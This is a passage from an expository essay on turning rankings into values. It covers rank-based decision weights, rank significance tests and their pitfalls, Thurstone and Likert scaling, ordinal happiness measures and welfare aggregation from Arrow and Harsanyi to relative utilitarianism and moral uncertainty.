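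Another test compared rank-based weights with the numerical weights that participants or experts had given in three real decisions. Stillwell and Edwards (1979) reported it in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, which preceded their 1981 article with David Seaver. For seven plans to desegregate schools in Los Angeles, the plans' values under every rank-based formula tested correlated at 0.98 or more with their values under the judged weights, compared with at most 0.92 for equal weights. For 31 cars, reciprocal weights did best, with a correlation of 0.93 against 0.80 for rank-sum weights. For six hypothetical nuclear waste sites, rank-sum weights did better than reciprocal weights. On a measure of agreement between rankings that equals 1 when they are identical, rank-sum weights scored 0.87, equal weights 0.73 and reciprocal weights 0.33.

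Stillwell and Edwards also explain why weights matter more in decisions than in prediction. A sensible buyer first discards any car that another car matches or beats on every criterion. The remaining cars tend to be strong on one criterion and weak on another, so the choice between them depends on the weights. In their made-up example with four remaining cars, equal weights and the buyer's own weights produced values that correlated at 0.90, yet equal weights selected a car worth 17% less to the buyer.

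Three decisions are a small sample, and the centroid formula did not yet exist in 1979. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight formulas with a large sample of real weights. Danielson and Ekenberg's combined formula came closest on average, and rank-sum weights were generally next best. A formula in which each weight is 0.716 times the previous one did as well as the combined formula on three of the four measures. With four criteria, it gives weights of about 0.39, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.14, which are much flatter than the centroid weights, and those did relatively poorly. These results are better evidence for equal steps than any simulation, although the real weights also depended on how people were asked for them.

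### Ranks in significance tests

Statisticians can use ranks without assuming anything about the spacing between them. Suppose three patients take a drug, three do not, and a doctor ranks all six by how well they recover. If the drug has no effect, the treated patients are equally likely to occupy any three of the six places. There are 20 possible sets of three places, so the chance that they take the top three is 5%. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test adds up the treated patients' ranks and calculates how often chance alone would produce a total at least as extreme.

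The numbers 1 to 6 don't have to measure health for the test to be valid. Other scores for the six places would also work, because the probabilities come from shuffling the patients. The spacing of the scores affects only how well the test detects a real difference.

The Friedman test applies the same idea to several algorithms on many datasets. It ranks $m$ algorithms by accuracy within each of $n$ datasets and sums each algorithm's ranks. If the algorithms are equally good, every ordering is equally likely on every dataset, and each total should be near $n(m+1)/2$. Totals far from this value are evidence that the algorithms differ. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) note in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* that the test does not require accuracies on different datasets to be comparable, which helps when some datasets are much harder than others.

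### Average rank as a measure of quality

Researchers often treat an algorithm's average rank as a measure of how good it is. If the datasets are voters, this average rank is $m$ minus the algorithm's Borda score per voter. According to the *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine-learning package, when two algorithms differ significantly, users can consider the one with the lower average rank "better". But *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) points out that average rank strongly favours an algorithm that usually wins, but only by a little, over one that occasionally wins by a lot.

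The other algorithms in the comparison can also change how two algorithms compare with each other. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, algorithms A and B have the same average accuracy across 20 datasets, and each beats the other on ten of them by 30 percentage points.

| Algorithm | Accuracy on datasets 1–10 | Accuracy on datasets 11–20 | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 4 |
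| B | 80% | 50% | 2.5 |
| C | 55% | 45% | 4.5 |
| D | 60% | 85% | 2.5 |
| E | 65% | 90% | 1.5 |

A and B tie when compared alone, but B's average rank is 1.5 places better than A's when C, D and E are included. C, D and E all rank between A and B on the datasets where B wins, so each of those wins puts B four places ahead, while each of A's wins puts A only one place ahead because no algorithm ranks between them.

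The mean-ranks test, a common follow-up to the Friedman test, finds this difference significant. It declares two algorithms different if

$$|\bar R_A - \bar R_B| \ge z^* \sqrt{\frac{m(m+1)}{6n}}$$

where $\bar R$ is an algorithm's average rank and $z^*$ is a cut-off adjusted for the number of comparisons. Here the right side is about 1.4. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference when all orderings are equally likely. That assumption was legitimate in the Friedman test, but researchers turn to the mean-ranks test only after the Friedman test has rejected it.

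The same formula can make a test miss real differences. Benavoli and colleagues simulated an algorithm B that was better than A by 1.5 standard deviations, together with three others that were far better than both. The extra algorithms almost never ranked between A and B, so the gap in average rank stayed the same, but the variance in the formula was five times as large as with two algorithms. A test of A against B alone detected the difference 94% of the time, while the mean-ranks test detected it 4.6% of the time.

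Real classifiers show the same dependence. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with hidden naive Bayes on 54 datasets, adding two of five other classifiers each time. The difference between the two was significant with seven of the ten possible additions. A researcher could exploit this by including weaker versions of a new algorithm. On datasets where the new algorithm beats an established rival, its weaker versions often rank between the two and widen the gap in rank. Where the rival wins, they rank below both and the gap stays the same.

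Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the results of the two algorithms being compared. The sign test counts how many datasets each algorithm wins. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences in accuracy by size, then compares the sum of the ranks for one algorithm's wins with the sum for the other's. It is usually better at detecting differences, but it assumes that the differences in accuracy are symmetrically distributed. For the two Bayes classifiers, the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of which other classifiers are in the pool, which is significant even after correcting for every comparison among the seven classifiers.

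The correction itself still depends on the pool, because each comparison needs stronger evidence when there are more of them. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared time series classifiers on 108 datasets, using signed-rank tests with a standard correction. When they replaced one weaker classifier with another, two leading classifiers swapped places by average rank, and the difference between them became significant. They propose publishing a matrix of pairwise results instead, in which the entry for any two algorithms doesn't depend on which others are included.

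## Ratings and ranks scored as measurements in psychology

Psychologists who wanted numbers from rankings could use the inconsistency of people's judgments, which voting theorists rarely did. Someone who compares the same two weights many times will sometimes call the lighter one heavier, and more often when the weights are close. Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), used the rate of such contradictions to measure how far apart two items are.

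### Distances from disagreement

Thurstone supposed that an item has a slightly different value for the observer on each occasion. These momentary values follow a normal distribution around the item's scale value $S$, and the observer picks whichever item has the higher value at that moment. The difference between two such values is also normal, so the distance between items 1 and 2 is

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

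Here $x_{12}$ is the share of judgments in favour of item 1, converted into standard deviations of a normal distribution (50% gives 0 and 84% gives 1). The two $\sigma$ terms measure how much each item's momentary value varies, and $r$ is the correlation between them. With a separate $r$ for every pair, the equations always have more unknowns than data, so Thurstone described five cases with different simplifying assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, $r$ is zero and all items vary equally. With their common standard deviation as the unit, the equation becomes $S_1 - S_2 = 1.41\,x_{12}$.

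If 76% of judgments favour handwriting specimen A over specimen B, that share corresponds to 0.71 standard deviations, and the distance from A to B is 1.41 × 0.71, or 1.0. If 76% also favour B over C, the distance from A to C should be 2.0, which implies that 92% will favour A over C. An observed share of 80% would count against the model. Kate Hevner checked the model this way on handwriting specimens in *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods*, and the predicted and observed proportions differed by less than 0.03 on average.

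Thurstone's method extracts an interval scale from judgments that contain only order, and it makes testable predictions, but it requires assumptions about how the judgments vary. For a single observer, Thurstone regarded normality as part of the definition of the scale, which he called "at best an artificial construct". For a group in which each person judges a pair once, he admitted that normality is a real assumption, safe only if prejudices for or against particular features do not split the group. The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one and requires a similar assumption when it pools many people's judgments.

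Case V also assumes that the momentary values of all specimens vary by the same amount. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone describes three specimens, A, B and C, where B's standard deviation is 1.5 times A's and C's is 1.5 times B's. B lies one of A's standard deviations above A, and C lies one of B's standard deviations above B. In both pairs 71% of judgments favour the better specimen, so Case V would make the two distances equal, although the second is 1.5 times the first.

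### From rank orders to scale values

Comparing 20 specimens in pairs takes 190 judgments per person, while ranking them is a single task. But Thurstone warned in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* that the difference in value between successive ranks is "ordinarily entirely unknown". He therefore used rankings only as a quick way to collect pairwise comparisons. For example, a ranking of four specimens contains six comparisons.

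Counting these judgments by hand for hundreds of people was slow, so Thurstone estimated the proportions from a table of how often each specimen landed in each place:

$$p_{B>A} = \sum_k p_{Ak}\, p_{B>k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_{Ak}\, p_{Bk}$$

Here $p_{Ak}$ is the share of judges who put A in place $k$, and $p_{B>k}$ is the share who put B in a better place than $k$. The second sum splits the cases where both would land in the same place. Hevner had 370 people rank 20 specimens and had already counted all 190 pairs. The formula's estimates differed from those counts by 0.8 percentage points on average.

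The law of comparative judgment converts these proportions into distances. Suppose 100 judges rank three specimens. Fifty choose the order A, B, C, 42 choose B, A, C, five choose A, C, B and three choose B, C, A. Then 55% prefer A to B, a distance of 0.18, and 95% prefer B to C, a distance of 2.33. If the ranks were equally spaced, B would be halfway between A and C, but on this scale B is 13 times as far from C as from A. The sum of the two distances predicts that 96% of the judges will prefer A to C, and 97% do.

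These distances come from disagreement between judges. A single ranking contains no disagreement, so every proportion is 0% or 100%, which corresponds to an infinite distance on the normal curve. Even with 370 judges, nobody ranked specimen 20 above specimen 1, so the distance between them has to be estimated from comparisons with specimens in between.

The method also differs from a Borda count of the same rankings, which in effect averages the shares of judges who prefer an option to each rival. In the simplest version of Case V, the option's scale value is the average of the distances that those shares imply. Moving a share from 50% to 60% raises the Borda score as much as moving it from 89% to 99%, but the first change adds 0.36 to the distance and the second adds 1.56.

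### Likert's two ways of scoring

In 1932 the psychologist Rensis Likert proposed a simpler way to measure attitudes than Thurstone's scales, which needed a panel of judges to place each statement on a scale first. Likert asked people how far they agreed with a series of statements, usually with five possible answers, and scored the answers directly.

His first method assumed that attitudes to each statement follow a normal distribution. Each answer then covers a slice of the curve, and its score is the average position within that slice, in standard deviations. His second method numbered the answers 1 to 5. Here are both sets of scores for a made-up statement that most people agree with.

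| Answer | Share of people | Normal score | Integer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 5% | −2.06 | 1 |
| Disagree | 10% | −1.30 | 2 |
| Undecided | 15% | −0.76 | 3 |
| Agree | 30% | −0.13 | 4 |
| Strongly agree | 40% | 0.97 | 5 |

With normal scores, the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is twice the step from "disagree" to "undecided", while integer scores make the two steps equal. But *A Study of the Likert Technique of Attitude Scale Construction* (1941) reports that when Likert added up people's answers across statements, the totals from the two methods correlated at 0.99. Likert recommended the integers because they took much less work.

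That correlation is good evidence that the choice between the two methods hardly affects how people compare with each other, but poor evidence that the steps are equal. Almost any increasing scores will correlate highly, because they put people in the same order. The two scorings in the table correlate at 0.99 despite their unequal steps. If people spread evenly over five answers, scores of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 still correlate at 0.98 with 1 to 5, although the top step is three times the bottom one.

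A comparison of averages can still reverse. Answers of 3 and 4 average higher than answers of 1 and 5 on the integer scores, but lower on the squared scores. Even a perfect correlation between Likert's two methods could not show that either is right, since people's attitudes might not follow a normal distribution.

### Stevens and Lord on averages

Stevens concluded from his classification of scales that researchers should summarise ordinal data with medians and percentiles, not means. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* quotes him as writing that means and standard deviations are "of questionable propriety" when only rank order is available.

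Lord (1953) replied with a fable in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. A machine sells numbers for football players' shirts, and the first-year students complain that theirs are too low. A statistician averages the numbers and finds that a random draw would almost never produce such a low mean. The professor in charge protests that football numbers only identify players, so nobody should average them. The statistician answers that the calculation works the same way whatever the numbers represent. The test is sound, and its conclusion that the draw was not random is useful.

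Lord was right that arithmetic doesn't depend on where numbers come from, but his example may not contradict Stevens. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, argue that the test concerned the machine's bias, not the players' identities. That bias lies on an interval scale, so averaging was legitimate under Stevens's own rule. The same distinction applies to ratings. If two groups average 3.9 and 3.5 on a five-point question, a test can show that the groups answer differently. To conclude that one group has a more favourable attitude on average, we also need to know how answers relate to attitudes.

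### What would justify an interval scale

*Theory of Measurement* (Luce and Suppes, 1974) describes measurement theory as the study of which qualitative relationships lead to meaningful numbers. The theory has two ways to construct an interval scale using only judgments of order.

One way to obtain an interval scale is to have people order differences, by asking whether they prefer A to B more strongly than they prefer C to D. The answers must be complete and transitive, and they must reverse if we swap the options within both pairs. Also, if the step from B to A is at least as large as the step from E to D, and the step from C to B is at least as large as the step from F to E, then the step from C to A must be at least as large as the step from F to D. If these conditions hold, the set of options is rich enough, and no difference is infinitely larger than another, then there is an interval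 scale whose differences match all the answers.

Conjoint measurement uses choices between options that vary in two ways, such as the size of a flat and the length of the commute, instead of asking people how strongly they prefer an option. Suppose an increase from 40 to 50 square metres exactly compensates a buyer for a commute of 20 minutes instead of 10, and an increase from 50 to 60 square metres does too. The two increases are then equal in value to this buyer.

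This works if the two attributes contribute to value separately. The buyer's ranking of sizes must not depend on the commute, nor the ranking of commutes on the size. The buyer's choices must also pass a test called double cancellation. For any sizes $a, b, c$ and commutes $x, y, z$, if the buyer weakly prefers $(a,y)$ to $(b,x)$ and $(b,z)$ to $(c,y)$, then the buyer must weakly prefer $(a,z)$ to $(c,x)$. This follows because, when each option's value is the sum of a size part and a commute part, adding the first two inequalities cancels the values of $b$ and $y$ and leaves the third.

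Both methods require far more information than a single ranking or agreement rating. A buyer's answers can also show that no suitable scale exists, whereas a researcher can number questionnaire answers from 1 to 5 whether or not such a scale exists.

### Errors from averaging ordinal answers

Psychologists rarely check whether the points on a rating scale are equally spaced. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) surveyed the articles in three leading psychology journals that mentioned "Likert". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the numbers as equally spaced. The paper then showed that this can produce false alarms, missed effects and effects in the wrong direction.

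The errors can arise even if the boundaries between answers are evenly spaced. Suppose four groups have normally distributed attitudes and choose from answers 1 to 5, with boundaries at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5.

| Group | Mean attitude | Standard deviation | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.00 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| Q | 4.00 | 2.0 | 3.67 |
| R | 4.30 | 2.0 | 3.85 |
| S | 4.56 | 2.0 | 4.00 |

P and Q have the same mean attitude but different average answers, so comparing the averages gives a false alarm. P and S have different mean attitudes but the same average answer, so the comparison misses a real difference. R has a higher mean attitude than P but a lower average answer, so the comparison puts them in the wrong order. These errors occur because the scale stops at 5. In the groups with varied attitudes, many people are far above 4.5 but can only answer 5, and fewer people are far enough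 below 1.5 to balance them. A larger sample makes the false alarm more likely because it gives a more precise estimate of the misleading averages.

Liddell and Kruschke found that combining several questions doesn't solve the problem either, since all of them can be distorted in the same direction. They recommend ordered-probit models, which estimate the boundaries together with the mean and spread of the underlying attitudes. In the example, such a model could recover the first two columns of numbers from the pattern of answers. Standard tests have done well in many simulations with skewed or coarse data, but a test that is reliable for comparing average answers can still lead to wrong conclusions about average attitudes.

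### Whether anyone can compare average happiness

Ordered-probit models of happiness assume a normal distribution of happiness. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that conclusions about average happiness depend on this assumption. Surveys ask people to choose an answer such as very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. If we exponentiate every person's happiness and every boundary between answers, each person still gives the same answer, so a lognormal distribution fits the data exactly as well as a normal one.

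The averages can nevertheless change places. If happiness $h$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$E\big[e^{ch}\big] = e^{c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Greater spread raises this average, so a group with a lower mean and a larger $\sigma$ overtakes the other once $c$ is large enough. Suppose one group has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.1. With $c = 1$, the averages become 1.82 and 1.83, and the second group is now happier. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread, the transformation $-e^{-ch}$ can reverse the order instead. Only exactly equal variances prevent both reversals, and Bond and Lang point out that these almost never occur in large samples.

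Their companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, re-examined nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability, and the U-shaped relation between happiness and age. None could be established without assumptions about the distribution of happiness. In an earlier version of the argument, Bond and Lang examined Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods. They found that whether the programme appeared to have made people happier depended on whether they assumed a normal or a lognormal distribution of happiness.

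Researchers can compare medians, which keep their order under any increasing transformation of the scale. But a median describes only the person in the middle and leaves out how much others gain or lose. Researchers can also collect more evidence about the scale. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) cites a proposal by Liu and Netzer to use response times. People tend to answer faster when their happiness is far from a boundary between answers, so response times contain information about how happiness varies among people who give the same answer.

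### How evenly people use a scale

Kaiser and Lepinteur accept that reversals are possible and ask how uneven a scale must be to produce one. They measure unevenness as

$$C = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the steps}}{\text{largest possible standard deviation}}$$

so $C$ is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale.

They asked people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to arrange sliders on a line to show how far apart they had taken the answers to be. Among the 883 who passed attention and comprehension checks, the average $C$ was 0.17, after corrections for low effort and for the about 36% who said they meant the steps to be equal. Other methods mostly gave similar or lower figures. Comparing people's ratings of their own height with their height in centimetres, for example, gave 0.14.

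A $C$ of 0.17 allows quite unequal steps, although Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild. On a scale from 0 to 10, someone has a $C$ of 0.17 if five of the ten steps are three times as large for them as the other five. Random slider positions give about 0.3. The slider task also relies on people's ability to describe how they used the numbers. Someone who knows that 7 is halfway between 6 and 8 may space the sliders evenly without feeling equal differences in satisfaction.

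To find out what such unevenness does to results, Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 regression coefficients from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. A coefficient $\beta$, such as the estimated effect of unemployment, can be written as

$$\beta = \sum_k \Delta_k\, b_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the size of the step above answer $k$ and $b_k$ is the estimated effect on the share of people who answer higher than $k$. If every $b_k$ has the same sign, no spacing can reverse the result. If the signs differ, a reversal needs large enough steps in the right places.

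About 60% of the coefficients change sign under some spacing of the scale, but only 25% do if $C$ stays below roughly 0.2. Many of these coefficients were control variables or close to zero. Among the results that the papers' conclusions relied on, almost none that were originally significant at the 5% level could be reversed within this range. Highly significant results tended to stay significant, while results just under the 5% threshold often did not. These findings are a good answer to the claim that happiness research cannot establish even the direction of an effect, provided that people space the scale in roughly the same way. Bond and Lang's tests reject the assumption that people share one way of reporting happiness, though Kaiser and Lepinteur found that differences in unevenness were largely unrelated to age, income and other characteristics.

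The sizes of effects are much less secure. In a regression on 1.2 million American responses, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated how much extra income would offset the loss of life satisfaction associated with unemployment. If the scale's steps are equal, someone on the median income of \$54,000 would need about \$226,000 more a year. Allowing a $C$ of 0.2 widens this to a range of \$186,000 to \$312,000. A policy that raises both incomes and unemployment could look beneficial or harmful depending on the spacing, even though everyone agrees on the direction of both effects.

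### Value as rank in memory

So far, rank has served as a substitute for value. Two psychological theories make it part of value itself. According to Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, developed in the 1960s, people judge an event by where it lies between the worst and best events in some comparison set and by its rank in that set:

$$J = w\,\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} + (1 - w)\,F$$

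Here $s$ is the event's magnitude, $F$ is the share of the other events that it exceeds, and $w$ is the weight on range, often close to one half. With $w = 0.5$, an event of magnitude 8 is judged 0.78 among events of 0, 1, 2 and 10, but only 0.53 among events of 0, 9, 9.5 and 10. The second judgment is lower because the event ranks lower in that set, even though its place in the range is the same.

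In decision by sampling, a theory Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006, the value of an amount depends only on its rank. A person compares the amount with others drawn from memory or the surroundings, and its value is the share of them that it exceeds. This would explain why extra money usually matters less the more one has, because people come across small sums more often than large ones. Suppose someone remembers gains of £5, £10, £20, £50, £200 and £1,000. A gain of £30 exceeds three of them, £100 exceeds four and £500 exceeds five, so going from £30 to £100 adds as much value as going from £100 to £500. There is also some evidence for rank outside the laboratory. In 2010 Christopher Boyce, Brown and Simon Moore reported that the rank of people's income within a comparison group predicted their life satisfaction better than the income itself.

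If decision by sampling is right, treating the steps between ranks as equal is exactly correct, but only within the set of options the person remembers. Maya and Tom both rank flat A first, B second and C last. Suppose each has also seen eight other flats, which Maya places between B and C and Tom places between A and B. Counting the flats that each option beats gives A, B and C scores of 10, 9 and 0 for Maya and 10, 1 and 0 for Tom, which are the utilities they started with. Ranking only the three vacant flats gives both of them 2, 1 and 0. The theory therefore supports adding up ranks from people's own comparison sets, and counts against adding up ranks from a short list provided by a researcher or election.

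Even the right comparison sets would not provide the common unit needed for a sum across people, because the theory gives no reason to think that winning every comparison is worth the same to Maya as to Tom. It is also unclear whether a new comparison changes how good something feels or only how people describe it. If Maya tours several terrible flats and then rates B more highly, she may enjoy living there more, or she may only have changed her standard for a high rating.

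Sums are a larger problem when people share a comparison set. Suppose five colleagues judge their salaries only by rank among themselves, and each salary's value is the fraction of the other four that it exceeds. With no ties, the values are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The total is 2.5, and it stays at 2.5 if the employer doubles or halves every salary. Promoting one colleague past another shifts value between them but leaves the total unchanged. In Parducci's theory the average can rise, but only through the range term, because the rank term $F$ always averages one half over a full set without ties.

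## From individual rankings to sums of welfare

Welfare economists study which policies and allocations are better for a whole society, so they have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham and his followers proposed adding up everyone's happiness. By the middle of the twentieth century, many economists had abandoned this approach, because preference orderings were enough to explain what people buy, and purchases could not show whether a loaf of bread gave Maya more satisfaction than it gave Tom.

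These economists fell back on the Pareto criterion, under which one outcome is better than another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. The criterion needs only rankings, but it leaves most questions open. It doesn't rank giving flat A to Tom above or below giving it to Maya, because each of them wants it. Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) gives the example of a tax on a single commodity. Abolishing the tax could benefit everyone if the government also redistributed income suitably, but many redistributions would achieve this, and the criterion doesn't determine which one to choose.

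Arrow wanted to know whether individual rankings could provide a complete social ordering. He assumed that utility is "not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics". His social welfare function therefore takes one ranking from each person and returns a ranking for society. If people rank the options the same way in two situations, the social ranking is the same in both, even if people have much more at stake in one than in the other. His condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives also means that society's choice from a set of options can't depend on how people rank options outside that set. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no such function can meet all of his conditions.

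Giving each person a cardinal utility isn't enough to escape this result. Peitler and Schlag (2024) note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that the impossibility remains even if everyone has von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences over lotteries. We still need a way to compare one person's unit of utility with another's.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 how far one can get without such a comparison. His theorem has three premises. Every person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Society's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too. And society respects unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society, and if somebody prefers one and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it as well. Social value must then have the form

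$$W(x) = c + \sum_i w_i\, u_i(x)$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility and the weights $w_i$ are positive.

The proof relies on expected utility being linear in probabilities. Because society respects unanimous indifference, two lotteries must have the same social value if each person gets the same expected utility from both, so $W$ depends only on the list of individual utilities. A fair coin toss between two outcomes puts each person's utility halfway between its two values, and the social value must also be halfway between its two values. The same reasoning applies to other probabilities, and the only functions that preserve all such mixtures are weighted sums plus a constant. The weights can all be positive because society also prefers one lottery to another whenever someone strictly prefers it and nobody has the opposite preference.

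The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights are. In the example of the flats, giving A to Tom and B to Maya is worth $10w_T + 9w_M$, and the reverse is worth $w_T + 10w_M$. Tom should therefore get A unless Maya's weight is at least nine times his. Harsanyi's premises don't rule that out, so they are compatible with either allocation.

Critics have questioned the premises too. The economist Peter Diamond objected that society may reasonably violate independence. If Maya and Tom have equal claims to the only vacant flat, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to Maya, even if society considers the two outcomes equally good. A defender can reply that the description of the outcome should include whether the choice was fair. Amartya Sen questioned whether the theorem is about welfare at all. Two people might benefit equally from every flat, but if one is more cautious, they might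 accept different gambles and so have different von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The theorem also requires agreement about probabilities. Peitler and Schlag cite a result by Philippe Mongin that if people disagree about how likely events are, society generally cannot both maximize expected utility and respect unanimity.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify average utility as the target when training language models on human preferences. The theorem supports a weighted sum, but justifying an unweighted average also requires a reason to think everyone's utilities are in the same unit.

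### Just noticeable differences as a unit

In 1952 the statistician Leo Goodman and the economist Harry Markowitz looked for that unit in the limits of people's discrimination. Nobody can tell apart options that are almost equally good, so Goodman and Markowitz supposed that each person has a finite number of levels of preference. Moving up one level is the smallest improvement the person can notice. Their method numbers each person's levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, then adds the numbers across people:

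$$W(x) = \sum_i L_i(x)$$

where $L_i(x)$ is the level on which person $i$ places outcome $x$. If Maya's and Tom's levels match their original utilities for the flats, the method gives A to Tom. Unlike a Borda count of the three flats, it counts the empty levels between them.

Society ranks outcomes by the sum of people's levels if it meets three conditions: it obeys the Pareto criterion, it is indifferent when two people swap levels, and its preference between two outcomes depends only on how many levels each person gains or loses, not on where they start. If Maya and Tom are the only people, levels of (1, 0) are as good as (0, 1), since they have only swapped levels. Because starting points don't matter, moving one level from Maya to Tom always leaves society indifferent, so (7, 2) is as good as (6, 3). Transfers like this connect any two outcomes with the same total, so those outcomes are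 equally good, and the Pareto criterion puts higher totals above lower ones.

Ignoring starting points makes all steps equal within a person, so moving from level 1 to level 2 counts as much as moving from 8 to 9. Someone who thinks relief from misery matters more than extra comfort would reject this. The condition about swaps makes steps equal between people, so Maya's step counts as much as Tom's. Both equalities are ethical assumptions that no experiment on perception could establish.

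Experiments could, however, find the levels. Psychologists define a just noticeable difference as the smallest change that a person detects with a given probability, typically 75%. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, build on the mathematician Duncan Luce's observation that people cannot taste one extra grain of sugar in their coffee, although enough grains make an obvious difference. In their model, person $i$ prefers $x$ to $y$ only if $u_i(x) - u_i(y)$ exceeds a threshold $\delta_i$, and society has its own threshold $\delta_0$. They assume that when only one person's goods change, society prefers the change if and only if that person does. For outcomes whose utilities differ by whole numbers of thresholds, social value is then

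$$W(x) = c + \sum_i \frac{\delta_0}{\delta_i}\, u_i(x)$$

The assumption already implies equality between people. If society notices a change exactly when the affected person does, Maya's smallest noticeable gain and Tom's must both be worth $\delta_0$.

This unit gives sensible answers in some cases. A starving person notices what an extra dollar buys, while someone who spends \$500 a day does not, so counting noticeable differences favours progressive taxation. But people can notice fine differences in things that matter little to them. Argenziano and Gilboa consider two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary, to be divided between a connoisseur and a layperson. The connoisseur notices many steps between the wines and the layperson few, so maximizing the sum gives the connoisseur the better bottle. They reply that the layperson could learn to appreciate good wine, and that a sum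 over a lifetime might justify giving the layperson some of the good wine now as an investment.

That reply only works for people who can learn, and the objection applies equally to permanent differences. If Maya is an architect who notices ten times as many differences between flats as before, her levels rise tenfold, and the sum is now highest when she, rather than Tom, gets flat A. But noticing more differences doesn't show that she would suffer more in flat B.

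The model that Aouad and colleagues use has a unit of the same kind. Every user's choices contain the same amount of random noise, so a utility gap of about 1.1 always means a 75% chance of choosing the better response. Averaging these utilities treats one noticeable difference as equally valuable for everyone. A user who answers carefully appears to have larger utilities than one who cares just as much but answers erratically.

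### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism takes its unit from the range of each person's preferences. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave axioms for it in 1999. It rescales each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds:

$$W(x) = \sum_i \frac{u_i(x) - \min u_i}{\max u_i - \min u_i}$$

Dhillon and Mertens take the minimum and maximum over all possible options, while one of the two rules that Peitler and Schlag derive takes them over the current menu. Both approaches use people's choices among lotteries to place the middle options, rather than assuming equal spacing within a person, but they assume that the distance from worst to best is worth the same for everyone. This assumption is most doubtful with a short menu, where one person's options may range from a good meal to a slightly better one and another's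 from an allergic reaction to a good meal.

Suppose eleven neighbours are deciding what to do with a vacant plot. The table gives their utilities, scaled from 0 to 1, and the totals under three rules.

| | Allotments | Basketball court | Café | Dog park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for each of six neighbours | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Utility for each of the other five | 0 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
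| Borda score | 18 | 15 | 22 | 11 |
| Relative utilitarian total | 6 | 5 | 2.67 | 2.51 |
| Total with equal variances | 14.0 | 14.1 | 7.5 | 7.1 |

The Borda count selects the café because everyone ranks it second, although it is almost worthless to six of them. Relative utilitarianism uses the lottery information and selects the allotments.

The last row divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation before adding, which makes everyone's variance equal. The standard deviation is 0.43 for the first six neighbours and 0.35 for the other five, so dividing reduces the influence of the six, and the basketball court narrowly wins. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends this method for combining moral theories that have cardinal values but no common unit, so that equally likely theories have equal influence.

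One of their arguments is geometric. A theory that assigns every option the same value has no influence on a decision, so the distance between a theory's values and the nearest set of equal values is a natural measure of its influence. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values. Their other argument concerns a decision-maker who has no idea how to divide credence among theories. A tiny increase in credence in any theory should then improve the expected decision by the same amount, measured by that theory's values, and this happens only if all the theories have equal variance.

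Their example against equal ranges is a person with 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad an outcome can be. The worst possible outcome under the utilitarian theory is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If the two theories have equal ranges across all possible decisions, telling a lie is as bad under the absolutist theory as that outcome is under the utilitarian one. The person then shouldn't lie to a murderer to save their family, despite having only 1% credence in the ban. Setting the variances equal instead gives a smaller range to a theory that puts nearly all options at one extreme or the other.

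These arguments are about influence and do not show that people with equal variances have equal amounts at stake. MacAskill and colleagues accept this and offer the method only for theories with no true rate of exchange. The neighbours may well differ in how much they would really gain, so equal variance is as much an assumption for them as equal range.

### Moral theories as voters

Some moral theories may have no cardinal values to rescale. On *Moral Uncertainty*'s reading of Immanuel Kant, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone, but the question of which gap is larger has no answer. A person who gives some credence to such a theory has to combine different theories' rankings, much as an election combines voters' rankings. *Impartial Ordinalism* (Nehring 2023) treats such single-person problems as a question about rational decisions rather than political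 philosophy.

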